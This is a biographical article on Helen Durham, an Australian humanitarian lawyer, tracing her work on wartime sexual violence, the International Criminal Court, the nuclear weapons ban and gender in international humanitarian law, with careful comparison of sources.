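# Helen Durham: humanitarian lawyer, from the Australian Red Cross to the ICRC

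## How did Helen Durham come to specialise in the law of war?

Helen Durham (born 23 March 1968 in Mount Isa, Queensland) is an Australian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war. From 2014 to 2022 she headed the law and policy department of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that works in armed conflicts and has a role, given to it by states, in promoting and developing IHL. During those years the ICRC first asked states to define how much control people must keep over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It later asked states for a treaty on these weapons. Durham says in *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*, a 2025 Devpolicy Talks interview, that she worked with the ICRC's president on the call for a treaty. Her earlier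 work was on war crimes, mainly sexual violence, and on teaching the law to soldiers and governments.

### The law and the organisations

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. Its central texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which cover the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Two Additional Protocols followed in 1977. Other treaties restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers.

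Two rules govern most decisions about attacks. Distinction requires the parties to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian property, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot, but must call off the raid if it would probably kill so many civilians in the flats next door that the deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the depot. Both rules require a judgement about each attack in its circumstances, which is why they come up so often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

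The Red Cross Movement consists of the ICRC, about 190 National Societies and their international federation. The ICRC dates from 1863. Its mandate stems from the Geneva Conventions, according to Devex's *A pledge to humanity*. Its staff visit detainees, carry messages between separated families, and talk in confidence to governments and armed groups. A National Society, such as the Australian Red Cross, works mainly in its own country. Most Australians know theirs for disaster relief, first aid and support for blood donation, according to Australian Red Cross' *Henry Dunant's legacy*, but it is also responsible for spreading knowledge of IHL in Australia. Durham worked for the Australian Red Cross twice and for the ICRC twice.

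### Melbourne, Bangkok and the building unions

Durham grew up in Eltham, on the edge of Melbourne. When she was about ten she lived in Thailand, where she saw refugees who had come across the Cambodian border. She began an arts degree at the University of Melbourne and took up law because it offered a more "structural and concrete way" to change things, she said in Melbourne Law School's *The right balance between courage and compassion* (2022). As a student she protested, waitressed, taught English to new arrivals from Vietnam and dropped out for a year, according to Patterson's *From activist to international guardian* (2014). Her future husband, the musician Greg Arnold, wrote "Happy Birthday Helen" for her 22nd birthday, and it became a hit for his band, Things of Stone and Wood.

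For her honours thesis, Durham asked Victoria Legal Aid what research would be useful. The answer led her to study domestic violence in Vietnamese communities and why legal remedies did not seem to work there. The law school dates her honours degree to 1991, but the CV attached to her *Statement of Candidacy* (2024) for a Red Cross post gives 1992 for both law and arts.

She then went to Bangkok, where she interned at a large law firm by day. At night she lived among sex workers and helped their collective with legal problems. By her own account, she arrived expecting to have the answers, but many of the women were supporting whole communities in northern Thailand and did not want a foreign graduate to save them. Durham has told this story in several interviews, always as a lesson in asking people what they need before offering help.

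Back in Melbourne, she was admitted to practice in 1993 and worked for about two years at Holding Redlich, a labour law firm. She handled personal injury claims and spent one day a week on site as a solicitor for the builders' labourers' union. The job ended what she called her "illusion of justice", the belief that the side in the right will win. It also accustomed her to rough, male workplaces. She told Devpolicy Talks that the soldiers she later taught the law of war in Aceh, Indonesia, were easier than the unions. She then moved from the firm to Asialink, a University of Melbourne centre for engagement with Asia. There, according to the Australian Women's Register's *Durham, Helen*, she set up a leadership programme and looked at how people in business and culture understand human rights.

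### Gathering evidence of rape as a war crime

In the mid-1990s Durham received a letter from a friend who was helping survivors of sexual violence in the former Yugoslavia. Durham told the student magazine upstart that the survivors wanted a clear legal precedent that rape was a war crime. Women's Agenda's *One amazing career* reports that when she contacted the Department of Foreign Affairs, officials told her to "get the evidence yourself". She and a group of other lawyers, working as volunteers, interviewed refugees from the conflict who had settled in Australia. They sent the evidence to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council had set up in The Hague in 1993.

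A precedent was needed because, although rape in war was already unlawful, the treaties were vague about it and courts had barely applied them. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, the Hague Convention of 1907 referred to family honour and rights, so that rape appeared as an offence against a family's good name. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 says that women must be protected against rape, again as an attack on their honour. The essay is therefore not quite right to say that the 1949 Conventions did not name rape, but they did leave it off their lists of "grave breaches", the violations whose suspects every state must either prosecute or hand over. The second Protocol of 1977, on civil wars, classed rape as an outrage on personal dignity.

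Prosecutors had made little use of any of this. Durham counts no case of sexual violence in the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War and one in the Tokyo trials (RedR Australia, *Dr. Helen Durham is balancing courage and compassion*, 2023). The Yugoslav tribunal's statute named rape only as a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. To charge a guard's rape of one prisoner as a war crime, a prosecutor had to use another heading, such as torture or inhuman treatment, and could not be sure that the judges would accept it.

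Judges settled much of the question within a few years. In September 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor, of genocide and crimes against humanity, and held that rape could be part of both. In the South Sydney Herald's *Law and peace* (2014), Durham called this "the first big breakthrough". Later in 1998 the Yugoslav tribunal convicted a camp official of torture for raping prisoners, and in 2001 it convicted Bosnian Serb soldiers of rape and enslavement as crimes against humanity.

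It is hard to establish how much the Melbourne interviews contributed. Patterson writes that they formed part of the case in which the tribunal ruled that systematic rape was a crime against humanity. Her description fits the 2001 judgment, but she does not name the case. The other accounts are based on Durham's own telling and describe the interviews only as a contribution. Durham regularly adds that many other people worked on the same problem, and survivors, journalists and women's groups in several countries were indeed collecting testimony at the time.

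### The doctorate

By now Durham had gone back to university for a master's degree, which became a doctorate. She studied the part that community groups and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) play in international criminal prosecutions, especially for sexual violence. Formally they had almost none, since states create the tribunals, prosecutors choose the charges and judges decide the cases. Yet volunteers like her own group were finding witnesses, and campaigners were protesting when indictments left out rape. Copelon argues in *Gender Crimes as War Crimes* that both UN tribunals failed at first to prosecute sexual violence and that intervention by NGOs did much to change this. Nobody yet knew what place such groups would have in a permanent criminal court, because states were still negotiating whether and how to create one.

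A Queen's Trust scholarship took Durham to New York University, where she could follow those negotiations at the United Nations in person. The University of Melbourne awarded her doctorate, a Doctor of Juridical Science, in 2000. Some profiles, including GLOW Red's *We have to be as humanitarian towards each other as we are*, describe it as a New York doctorate, and Durham has done so herself. Her CV lists both universities. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Helen Durham* page and her 2019 interview with ATLAS, a network of women in international law, both attribute the doctorate to Melbourne.

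She returned to the theme in a 2012 journal article on the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, an umbrella group of NGOs. Its members wrote papers, lobbied delegates, produced daily updates and supplied the press with information. Durham concluded that they had a significant role in creating the court's statute, but she also described philosophical differences among them and a tension between diversity and efficiency.

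### The Australian Red Cross and the Rome negotiations

Durham finished the doctorate while working at the Australian Red Cross, which had hired her as national manager of its IHL programme. Her CV and LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, date the start of that job to 1996, while the Australian Women's Register and Melbourne Law School give 1997.

Before Durham's appointment, the Australian Red Cross had already formed a national committee in 1978 to spread knowledge of IHL, and since 1991 it had run a regular four-day course for army, navy and air force personnel. Durham worked closely with Tim McCormack, a professor of international law, to extend this teaching among universities, government, the armed forces and the public. She dealt with committees around the country, joined military exercises with the Australian Defence Force and taught journalists what the law allows and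 forbids. More than once, when she arrived to lecture officers, somebody mistook her for the secretary and asked for coffee or photocopies. She told ATLAS that she tried to respond with humour and then gave the lecture.

McCormack (2015), in *Australian Red Cross leadership in the promotion of international humanitarian law*, presents the programme as a model for other countries. He reports that Australian universities accounted for over 23% of full-text views among the top twenty institutional users of the ICRC's law journal between 2011 and mid-2014, a striking share for a country of 24 million people. This is evidence of academic interest, but only weak evidence of how Australian soldiers behave. McCormack also had a leading part in the work he was describing.

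In 1998 Durham joined the ICRC's delegation to the conference in Rome that negotiated the statute of the International Criminal Court. After five weeks of talks, 120 states voted on 17 July to adopt the statute. The ICRC had no vote because it is not a state. *Candle in the dark* (Chaffey, 2010) describes the delegation's task as making sure that negotiators heard the ICRC's views. Durham later recalled that American diplomats sometimes seemed to offer help while putting up "a few roadblocks".

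The Rome Statute provided the legal clarity that the women had asked for. It names rape, sexual slavery, enforced prostitution, forced pregnancy and enforced sterilisation as war crimes, and as crimes against humanity when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The Carnegie Council essay gives most of the credit for this to women's rights activists, who worked largely through the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice. The record supports only that Durham was one member of a delegation that could advise and persuade. Some later profiles, including the Victorian Government's *Dr Helen Durham AO*, go further and credit her with a "key role" in creating the court.

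The court could begin work only after 60 states had ratified the statute, and it came into being on 1 July 2002. Australia ratified that morning, just in time to join as an original member. A parliamentary committee had recommended ratification in May, and by McCormack's count six of its eleven recommendations copied wording from Australian Red Cross submissions and two more drew on them. Durham ran the Society's IHL programme for most of the years between Rome and ratification, but McCormack credits the organisation without specifying her share.

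Her lectures to military audiences changed once the court existed. She told Chaffey that before then she would have had to admit that war criminals would very probably escape prosecution, but by 2010 she could no longer say that.

### The Pacific, the university and the return

Durham had already done short missions for the ICRC in Burma, Aceh and the Philippines when she joined its staff in 2002. She headed its Australian office in Sydney and was legal adviser to its Pacific delegation, based in Suva, Fiji. Her remit covered sixteen countries. She helped governments ratify IHL treaties and then write them into national law, including rules against misuse of the red cross emblem. She also trained soldiers, or police where a country had no army, and members of non-state armed groups. The job gave her the idea for a project on Pacific customs of restraint in war.

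She also visited detainees in Myanmar, Indonesia and the Philippines. On one visit, in an Asian country she will not name, she met a boy whom fighters had used as a porter. He had a dislocated hip after being thrown from a truck and was doing hard labour in chains. Durham could carry messages to his family and get him better food, but she could not get him to a hospital.

Her silence about the country is part of the ICRC's method. Its delegates gain entry to prisons because governments trust them not to take sides or speak publicly about what they see. For the same reason, they do not give evidence to war crimes tribunals, and the rules of the International Criminal Court protect the ICRC from having to do so. Durham had entered the field by collecting testimony for prosecutors, which ICRC staff could not do. She told Patterson that this restraint went against her activist instincts, but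 she argued that changing what people do requires their trust, which sometimes "means withholding judgement" and leaving denunciation to groups such as Amnesty International.

The constant travel became difficult after her second child was born in 2004, and she moved to a part-time position as Director of Research at the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law, at Melbourne Law School, where she taught a master's course on women, war and peacebuilding and supervised doctoral students. Her CV lists the Pacific post until 2006, but the Australian Women's Register describes three years of the work, which would mean it ended in 2005. She told ATLAS that leaving had felt lonely and that she had wondered whether she would get back in.

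She returned to the Australian Red Cross in 2008 as head of international law and principles, and in 2012 became Director of International Law and Strategy. The second post covered government relations, policy and planning as well as law. She also helped the ICRC with new commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, particularly on the provisions that protect women.

Weapons became a large part of her work in this period. Robert Tickner, then chief executive of the Australian Red Cross, wanted the Movement to speak out against nuclear weapons, and Durham began working on the subject with him. According to the Victorian Government, she played a key role in drafting the resolution that followed, which the Movement's Council of Delegates adopted in November 2011. It appealed to states to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again and to negotiate a ban. The ICRC later appointed her to its directorate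 in Geneva for a four-year term from 1 July 2014.

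## What did she do at the ICRC, and what has she done since?

In July 2014 Durham joined the ICRC's six-member executive body, the directorate. She left in June 2022 after two four-year terms, which she told LSJ was the limit for a director. Nils Melzer, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, took over a reorganised department on 1 July, according to the ICRC.

She was the first woman to lead the ICRC's legal and policy work and, by her own account, the first Australian in the directorate. A 2014 profile in the South Sydney Herald calls her the directorate's first non-Swiss citizen, but Durham herself claims only to be the first non-Swiss person to run the law and policy department. The ICRC's announcements of the 2010 and 2014 directorates do not give nationalities, so they neither confirm nor refute the Herald's claim. The ICRC was already recruiting directors from outside by 2010,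 when its team included a human resources director from the metals company Alcoa.

Some colleagues, especially former soldiers, insisted on calling her "Madame directrice". She told Melbourne Law School that she faced boardrooms of people who spent the first five minutes waiting for her to fail. According to Durham, the director-general told her that the ICRC had hundreds of formal Swiss gentlemen to choose from and had picked her to change things. She found that her Australian informality made it harder to fit in than being a woman did. She enjoyed her second term more than her first.

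### Running the department

The department's lawyers advised on the law of war, including the law on weapons. Former military officers dealt with armed forces and armed groups, and policy staff and diplomats worked with governments and the United Nations. Durham was also responsible for the ICRC's New York office. She told Devpolicy Talks that her staff included 150 lawyers, about 40 of them in Geneva and the rest in conflict zones, and about 100 former officers, mostly colonels or above.

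Accounts of the department's size vary. Durham told LSJ it had 400 experts around the world and told Devpolicy Talks it had 500. The Responsible Investment Association Australasia, which has hosted her as a speaker, also uses 500, for lawyers, diplomats, former officers and policy makers together. Melbourne Law School counts over 100 policy makers, diplomats and former military staff combined, which is hard to reconcile with 100 former officers alone. The accounts agree only on the lawyers. The totals are undated and it is unclear whether they include support staff, so the department may have grown or Durham may have been rounding.

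None of these people could give orders to a government. States write the treaties and discipline their own soldiers, so the ICRC has to persuade them, in part by publishing legal interpretations. Between 2016 and 2020 it published new article-by-article commentaries on the first three Geneva Conventions. The commentaries are not binding, but military lawyers and judges consult them when a treaty's wording is unclear, and a convincing interpretation may end up in an army manual or a judgment.

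Much of her other work happened in private. Durham went regularly to the Pentagon, talked to the Russian military about access to Ukrainians, and met armed groups in Mogadishu. She preferred to start by asking how the ICRC could help solve a problem, because she found this worked better than telling people what to do. In 2022 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, drew criticism for meeting Russia's foreign minister after the invasion of Ukraine. Durham defended the meeting, arguing that nobody can open a humanitarian corridor without talking to the parties.

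She briefed the UN Security Council on subjects including women in war, counter-terrorism and cyber operations. Diplomats in New York wanted the ICRC's views on draft resolutions, sometimes in the early hours of the morning in Geneva. The wording can matter a great deal to aid workers. For instance, sanctions on the Taliban could have made an ordinary payment to an Afghan ministry an offence, until a Council resolution exempted humanitarian aid in December 2021. Durham and Christopher Harland called it a "hard won resolution" on the ICRC's blog.

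She also chaired meetings of states, sometimes with 200 diplomats in the room, and by her own estimate spent half her time in the field. In Gaza she talked to Hamas about letting families visit detained relatives, and she raised problems of this kind with governments in New York or Brussels. She told Melbourne Law School that a good day was helping to negotiate safe passage for 35,000 people before an attack on a city, but a week later she might hear that several colleagues had been killed.

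Her department sometimes got in the way of the ICRC's relief work. The director of operations had about 16,000 staff who needed governments' permission to set up hospitals and move supplies, while Durham's lawyers were pressing those same governments to give up a weapon. She called the tension healthy, because it forced the lawyers to decide which arguments were worth the trouble.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

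The ICRC had long opposed nuclear weapons when Durham arrived. Marcel Junod, an ICRC delegate, was the first foreign doctor to reach Hiroshima after the bombing of 6 August 1945. At an emergency hospital he found patients who needed repeated blood transfusions, but no donors and no doctors to match the blood. The ICRC called for abolition that September, and the wider Movement followed in 1948, according to the ICRC's *Never again*.

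The campaign Durham had joined in Australia returned to Junod's point. Governments usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of military security. The Movement asked them to consider what a detonation would do to people, and argued that no relief organisation could cope with the aftermath. Durham visited Hiroshima four or five times and met survivors and their families. She also talked to scientists about the risk that a nuclear war would cause famine far from the fighting.

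On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its parties must also help victims of their use and testing and clean up contaminated land. The treaty recognises the Movement's role in rousing public opinion, and the ICRC and its partners promised to promote it. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

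Durham told Devpolicy Talks that the ICRC had "played a strong role" and that she had led "a lot of those negotiations". The podcast's introduction drops "a lot of" and credits her with leading the treaty negotiations. That overstates her role, because states negotiated and adopted the treaty, and the ICRC had no vote. Her claim that she led much of the discussion inside the Movement is more plausible, because it fits her job and her earlier work on the 2011 resolution. She also lobbied governments interested in a ban, but she does not make clear which of them she persuaded, or of what.

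All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, so it does not bind them or remove any of their warheads. Durham conceded this in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons one year on*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, but argued that the treaty would reinforce the stigma against using nuclear weapons. She also expected it to discourage other states from acquiring them and to strengthen Article VI of the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

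She has since put the argument more bluntly: "You don't get smokers to develop anti-smoking law." On this view, a ban gives everyone else an agreed standard and a place to apply pressure, and over the years possession comes to look shameful, even to people in countries that never signed. Durham told LSJ that when she was younger she thought making a law finished the job, but she now sees it as the first step in changing how people behave. In the ICRC's *A Beacon of Hope* (2021), released as the treaty took effect, she called it "the start not the end of a long journey".

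In the same statement she said the treaty signalled that nuclear weapons were illegal under IHL. That is correct for the treaty's parties, but the law is less clear for other states. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake.

Durham usually compares nuclear weapons to landmines, which only partly supports her argument. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet production and trade fell sharply afterward, even among some states that hadn't joined. But between December 2025 and February 2026, five European states that border Russia left the treaty because they wanted the option of using mines again. Stigma evidently weakens when governments feel threatened, and nuclear-armed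 governments consider their nuclear weapons far more important to their survival than mines.

The nuclear ban treaty has gained members, but so far no nuclear-armed state has joined. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and 25 other signatories, according to the Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) puts the combined figure at 101 and notes that American allies, including Japan and Durham's own country, Australia, also remain outside. The treaty's first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. It is too early to tell whether Durham is right about the long run, and she gives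 no date by which her argument could be proved wrong.

### The forum that states refused

Durham's largest failure was over a modest-sounding idea, a regular meeting of the parties to the Geneva Conventions. Many human rights treaties require governments to report on what they have done to carry them out. The Geneva Conventions have no reporting system, and their parties do not meet regularly to discuss them. The Conventions do provide for neutral states to monitor the warring parties and for formal enquiries into alleged violations, but states have hardly used either procedure.

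In 2011 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings states and the Movement together every four years, asked for work on the problem. The ICRC and Switzerland began consulting governments in 2012, so Durham inherited the project halfway through. By late 2015 they had a proposal for an annual meeting where states would discuss common legal problems and report on their own compliance. Attendance and reporting would be voluntary, and nobody would discuss particular wars or accuse another state.

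The plan seemed a weak response to the bombing of hospitals. American aircraft had hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that October, and Maurer was complaining of "continued and blatant disrespect" for the law. In *Will new forum boost compliance with the rules of war?*, published just before the conference, Durham accepted that people who saw the wars on television would find it hard to have faith in a meeting in Geneva, but she thought it a mistake to underestimate how much states could learn from each other. Joanne Liu, the president of Médecins Sans Frontières, cautiously supported the plan because it might create some momentum.

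Some governments opposed even this. On 2 December 2015, days before the conference opened, Russia submitted a rival draft resolution for a group of nine states. The others were Belarus, Cuba, India, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria, Tajikistan and Venezuela, according to Pejic (2016) in *Strengthening compliance with IHL*. Durham remembers the opposition as led by "Russia, Iran and a few others", who feared that the forum would turn to prosecution or punishment. Iran did not sponsor the draft, though it may have opposed the plan in other ways.

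The conference could have voted, and its statutes required only a simple majority. But it usually works by consensus, and the organisers wanted every state to take part, since a system for checking compliance would be of little use if the states most likely to be criticised stayed away. The nuclear ban's supporters made the opposite choice two years later, adopting their treaty by vote without the nuclear powers, which could then ignore it. The ICRC and Switzerland got a resolution that every state could accept, but it only continued the talks. Maurer called the result disappointing in an ICRC statement on 10 December.

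Those talks ran from 2016 to 2019 under rules that made failure likely. Any outcome had to be voluntary and have everyone's consent, and no point was agreed until all of them were. By the fifth formal meeting, in December 2018, with 116 delegations present, supporters had stopped asking for the independent forum and wanted only a dialogue between the conferences held every four years. As safeguards, they proposed that states speak only about their own practice, that military and legal experts attend instead of politicians, and that nobody negotiate a text.

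Opponents were not satisfied, according to the summary that the ICRC and Switzerland circulated afterwards. Some said that regional meetings already did the job, or that the dialogue was the rejected forum under another name. A better objection was that a state describing its own practice as lawful could still cause a dispute if others thought it illegal. Supporters asked what further safeguards the doubters would need to take part, but the two sides came no closer. The meeting agreed only that the organisers should write a factual account of the talks. The resulting *Factual Report on the Proceedings of the Intergovernmental Process* (2019), by the ICRC and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, concluded that "the time was not ripe" for agreement.

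Durham responded within days in a blog post, *Strengthening compliance with IHL: Disappointment and hope*. She admitted "strong disappointment", but pointed out that no state had called better application of the law irrelevant or unimportant. She then turned to the law on bombing. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but states never adopted them, and further attempts failed in 1949 and 1957. The Additional Protocols finally updated the rules in 1977. She concluded that the ICRC should continue its efforts in other settings, however long they took.

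The history shows that a failed negotiation can be followed by a successful one. But it is less comforting than she made it sound, because the Second World War and the destruction of whole cities from the air happened during that half-century of delay. A government can also easily agree that the law matters while refusing to discuss how well it complies.

Some of the work continued by other routes. In 2019 the next International Conference agreed on a plan for states to apply IHL better at home. Britain published a voluntary report on its own record, and other states, including Switzerland, followed. The Red Cross lawyers Yvette Zegenhagen and Michael Meyer write in the Lieber Institute's *Improving Compliance with IHL* that by November 2021, eight states and eight National Societies had pledged to produce similar reports or help with them. They blame the original failure largely on a "multilateral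 ice-age" whose effects the organisers had underestimated. They also suggest that countries long left out of making the law were no longer willing to follow its traditional sponsors.

Asked in 2025 whether the forum would have made a difference in Gaza or Ukraine, Durham said it would be arrogant to claim so. But she thought regular discussion might have made it easier for governments to challenge one another when it mattered, and "certainly wouldn't have made it any worse".

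### After Geneva

Durham returned to Melbourne in 2022 and first went on tour with her husband's band, selling CDs and T-shirts. She also joined the board of Geneva Call, which tries to persuade armed groups to respect humanitarian rules. She listed that seat in 2025, but it is unclear whether she still holds it in late 2026.

In July 2023 she became chief executive of RedR Australia, which trains professionals for emergencies and sends them to governments, UN agencies and relief organisations. She wanted a job that used her experience, left more time for her family and was within cycling distance. In 2025 RedR had about 1,200 people on its roster, of whom a few hundred went out regularly and about 50 were in the field at any one time. They included an architect who helped design safer shelters in Romania for people fleeing Ukraine, and a health communications expert who worked on a rabies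 outbreak in Timor-Leste.

Durham's main aim is to keep this expertise in Australia. She worries that large contractors, often American, are taking over aid programmes. She wants more government departments to use RedR's roster, including for floods and fires in Australia, as the armed forces step back from some of that work. She also plans to expand RedR's training with short courses on IHL, the protection of civilians and the use of AI in humanitarian work.

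Robin Davies, who interviewed her for Devpolicy Talks, raised the precedent of the Australian Civilian Corps, a government roster that became expensive and collapsed because there were too few deployments to keep people interested. Durham replied that RedR's members keep their ordinary jobs until someone needs them, while a smaller core does most of the travelling. That keeps costs down, but RedR still depends on governments and agencies to pay for deployments, and cuts to foreign aid had already hurt its sister organisations in Britain and India. In RedR Australia's *2025 Annual General Meeting* (2025), she reports as chief executive on the first year of a strategy that runs to 2027.

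In October 2024, the International Conference elected her to the Standing Commission of the Movement, which prepares the Movement's conferences and guides the Movement between them. Members serve until the next conference, due in 2028. As of 2025, she also sat on the board of Sphere, which sets standards for humanitarian aid.

She received most of her honours around the start of her time in Geneva. She joined the Victorian Honour Roll of Women in 2014 and received a peace award from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in 2015. The Australian Women's Register records that she became an Officer of the Order of Australia in 2017 for "distinguished service to international relations". The citation also mentions legal education and the protection of women in war. She still teaches in the master's programme at Melbourne Law School, where she is a Professorial Fellow. The Responsible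 Investment Association Australasia listed both the fellowship and the RedR post in its 2026 conference programme.

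## What has she written, and what does she argue?

Durham has written mostly short pieces, such as book chapters, journal articles, speeches and posts on the ICRC's blog. The University of Melbourne lists 14 scholarly works. An early book, *The Changing Face of Conflict and the Efficacy of International Humanitarian Law* (1999), was a collection she edited with Tim McCormack. Since then she has written most often about women in war and why anyone should respect rules that armies so often break. She wrote much of this while working for the Red Cross, and she usually defends the law against people who think it has failed.

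### Women and war

In 2001 the lawyers Judith Gardam and Michelle Jarvis published a book arguing that IHL treats men's experience of war as the norm. They counted 42 provisions on women in the Geneva Conventions and the 1977 Protocols, 19 of which dealt with women as mothers. The treaties described sexual violence in terms of chastity and modesty. Prisoners of war, who are mostly men, had a detailed code of protection, while people in refugee camps, who are mostly women, had very little.

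In her review *Women, armed conflict and international law*, Durham (2002) called the book excellent but said its expectations of IHL were too high. IHL is meant only to limit suffering during a war, not to correct inequality or rebuild a society afterwards. She argued that if IHL were used to judge societies, people would use theories of just war as an excuse to ignore the rules, as some were already doing in the fight against terrorism.

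This answers the complaint that IHL does not address inequality, but not the complaint about refugee camps, because better rules for camps would limit suffering in wartime, which she said was the law's purpose. Durham partly accepted the criticism, concluding that IHL "needs a comprehensive gender-based critique" and that Gardam and Jarvis had provided one. She was less generous about their criticism of the ICRC, some of which she called "unduly disparaging". She sounded more sympathetic in the ICRC's *A conversation with Dr Helen Durham* (2018), where she said their book had shown her the law's "strong masculine paradigm" and that the organisation needed to face the issues the book raised.

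The existing rules give women some specific protection. They ban rape, require separate sleeping quarters for women prisoners of war, and forbid captors to punish a woman prisoner more severely than they would punish one of their own male soldiers for a similar offence. Durham's main complaint is that people who discuss these rules picture women as victims and men as perpetrators, and so overlook the women who fight and the men who suffer sexual violence.

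*Listening to the Silences* (Durham and Gurd, 2005) collects personal and academic accounts to challenge that picture. One contributor, Penny Cumming, was an Australian soldier in Iraq when a child pointed a stick at her. She realised in time that it was not a weapon. Afterwards she concluded that she could kill a child if she had to, which made her confident that she could do her job, but not proud. When Durham used the passage in her teaching, it polarised her classes.

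Durham thinks the difficulty in dealing with women who kill is social. They pose few legal problems, because the law's rules on fighters and war criminals apply to both sexes. In *The dialogue of difference*, Durham and O'Byrne (2010) discuss Pauline Nyiramasuhuko, Rwanda's minister for women's affairs during the 1994 genocide, who was then awaiting judgment. In 2011 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted her of crimes including genocide and rape as a crime against humanity. Durham and O'Byrne argue that a better understanding of gender would make international humanitarian law more resilient and protect victims better.

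Morris and Durham (2011), a short chapter in *Women's Bodies and International Criminal Law*, examines the subject in the trials that followed the Second World War. It covers Tokyo, where the Allied tribunal treated rape as secondary to other crimes, and Rabaul in New Guinea, where Australian military courts tried Japanese personnel. These trials predate the period Durham studied in her doctorate.

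Durham made her most practical proposals at the end of her time in Geneva. In *Gendered impacts of armed conflict and implications for the application of IHL*, Durham, Droege and colleagues (2022) leave the wording of the treaties alone and ask commanders to apply it differently. Their example is the rule that an attacker must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Suppose an army sends text messages and drops printed leaflets on a town where many women cannot read and few own phones. Many of the people at risk will not receive or understand the warning, so it is less effective than the commander assumes. Radio broadcasts and leaflets with pictures would reach more of them.

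The same reasoning applies to other decisions. A commander who expects civilians to flee should ask whether women in the area can drive, and who will look after children and the sick. An army that damages a clinic should know whether it was the only one with female staff. Men lose out too, because soldiers may presume that any man of fighting age is a combatant and leave him out of their estimate of civilian deaths. Durham and her co-authors suggest starting with a simple checklist of such questions, and recording casualties by sex and age.

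This is a better answer to Gardam and Jarvis than the one Durham gave in 2002. It only requires commanders to notice inequality when it affects who will be hurt, rather than requiring the law to end inequality. Existing rules on civilian harm arguably demand this already. But those rules only require feasible precautions, so a commander who is short of time can say that a second kind of warning wasn't feasible.

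There is some evidence that the differences matter. *Gendered Impacts of Armed Conflict* (Murphy, 2022), the ICRC report on which the post was based, cites landmine figures from 2010. Most direct victims were men and boys, but 43% of injured women and girls died of their injuries, compared with 29% of injured men and boys. These figures support the claim that the same weapon can harm the sexes differently, but they don't show how many lives a better warning would save. The post gives no example of an army that changed its warnings and measured the result.

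Durham's own share of this work is hard to separate from her colleagues'. Vanessa Murphy, an ICRC legal adviser, drafted the report. Durham and Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, signed the foreword, where they wrote that the progress of the 1990s had in many ways stalled. The report came out of a 2021 meeting of legal experts that did not include government representatives, so it could not show whether armies would accept the advice. The ICRC later held a meeting with military practitioners, which produced ten recommendations two years after Durham had left, according to the ICRC's *Applying IHL with a gender perspective* (2024).

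In *Bridging IHL and WPS*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Anania (2026) still makes the older criticism that the law has gaps in its protection of women and contains gender stereotypes. She wants governments to connect IHL more closely with the UN's agenda on women, peace and security, as Durham and her co-authors recommended.

### Bombing and peacekeeping

In *Aerial bombardment of civilians*, a 2009 chapter in a history of twentieth-century bombing, Durham and McCormack explained the law that now governs air attack, which includes rules on warnings. Its main source is the first Additional Protocol, which spells out what distinction means for bombing. The Protocol bans attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. It also forbids treating several separate military targets in a city as one large target, as air forces often did in the Second World War. The United States has never joined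 the Protocol, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

*Documents on the law of UN peace operations* (2010), which Durham edited with Bruce Oswald and Adrian Bates, is a reference book. The rules for peacekeepers come from the UN Charter, Security Council resolutions, agreements with the host country and the UN's internal instructions. In a 1999 bulletin, for example, the Secretary-General told UN forces to observe IHL when they are fighting. The book puts such material in one place, which helps legal advisers on missions, who may need several of these texts at once.

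### Old limits on war in the Pacific

Durham's best-known project on law and culture set out to find older Pacific customs that had limited the suffering in war. It began while she was working with Tonga on ratifying treaties. The country's deputy prime minister told her to stop talking about Geneva because it made people think of "cuckoo clocks and chocolate", she told Devpolicy Talks. He was probably Langi Kavaliku, a former deputy prime minister whom the ICRC credits with inspiring the project.

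Durham coordinated the research for the ICRC booklet *Under the Protection of the Palm* (2009), which two colleagues wrote and edited. Nine law students from seven countries, all at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu, interviewed historians, museum curators and former prime ministers, and collected songs, poems and published accounts. Durham had already presented some of the findings in a 2008 journal article, *The Laws of War and Traditional Cultures*, which also considers the dangers of this kind of research.

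The thesis is that rules limiting war are neither new nor Western. In Vanuatu, for instance, a man could walk anywhere during a war if he held up a frond of the namele, a palm-like plant, and carried no weapon. The frond, which still appears on the national flag, worked much as the red cross emblem is meant to work. In Tuvalu, killing women and children was shameful. In parts of the Solomon Islands, attackers blew conch shells so villagers could prepare or run away.

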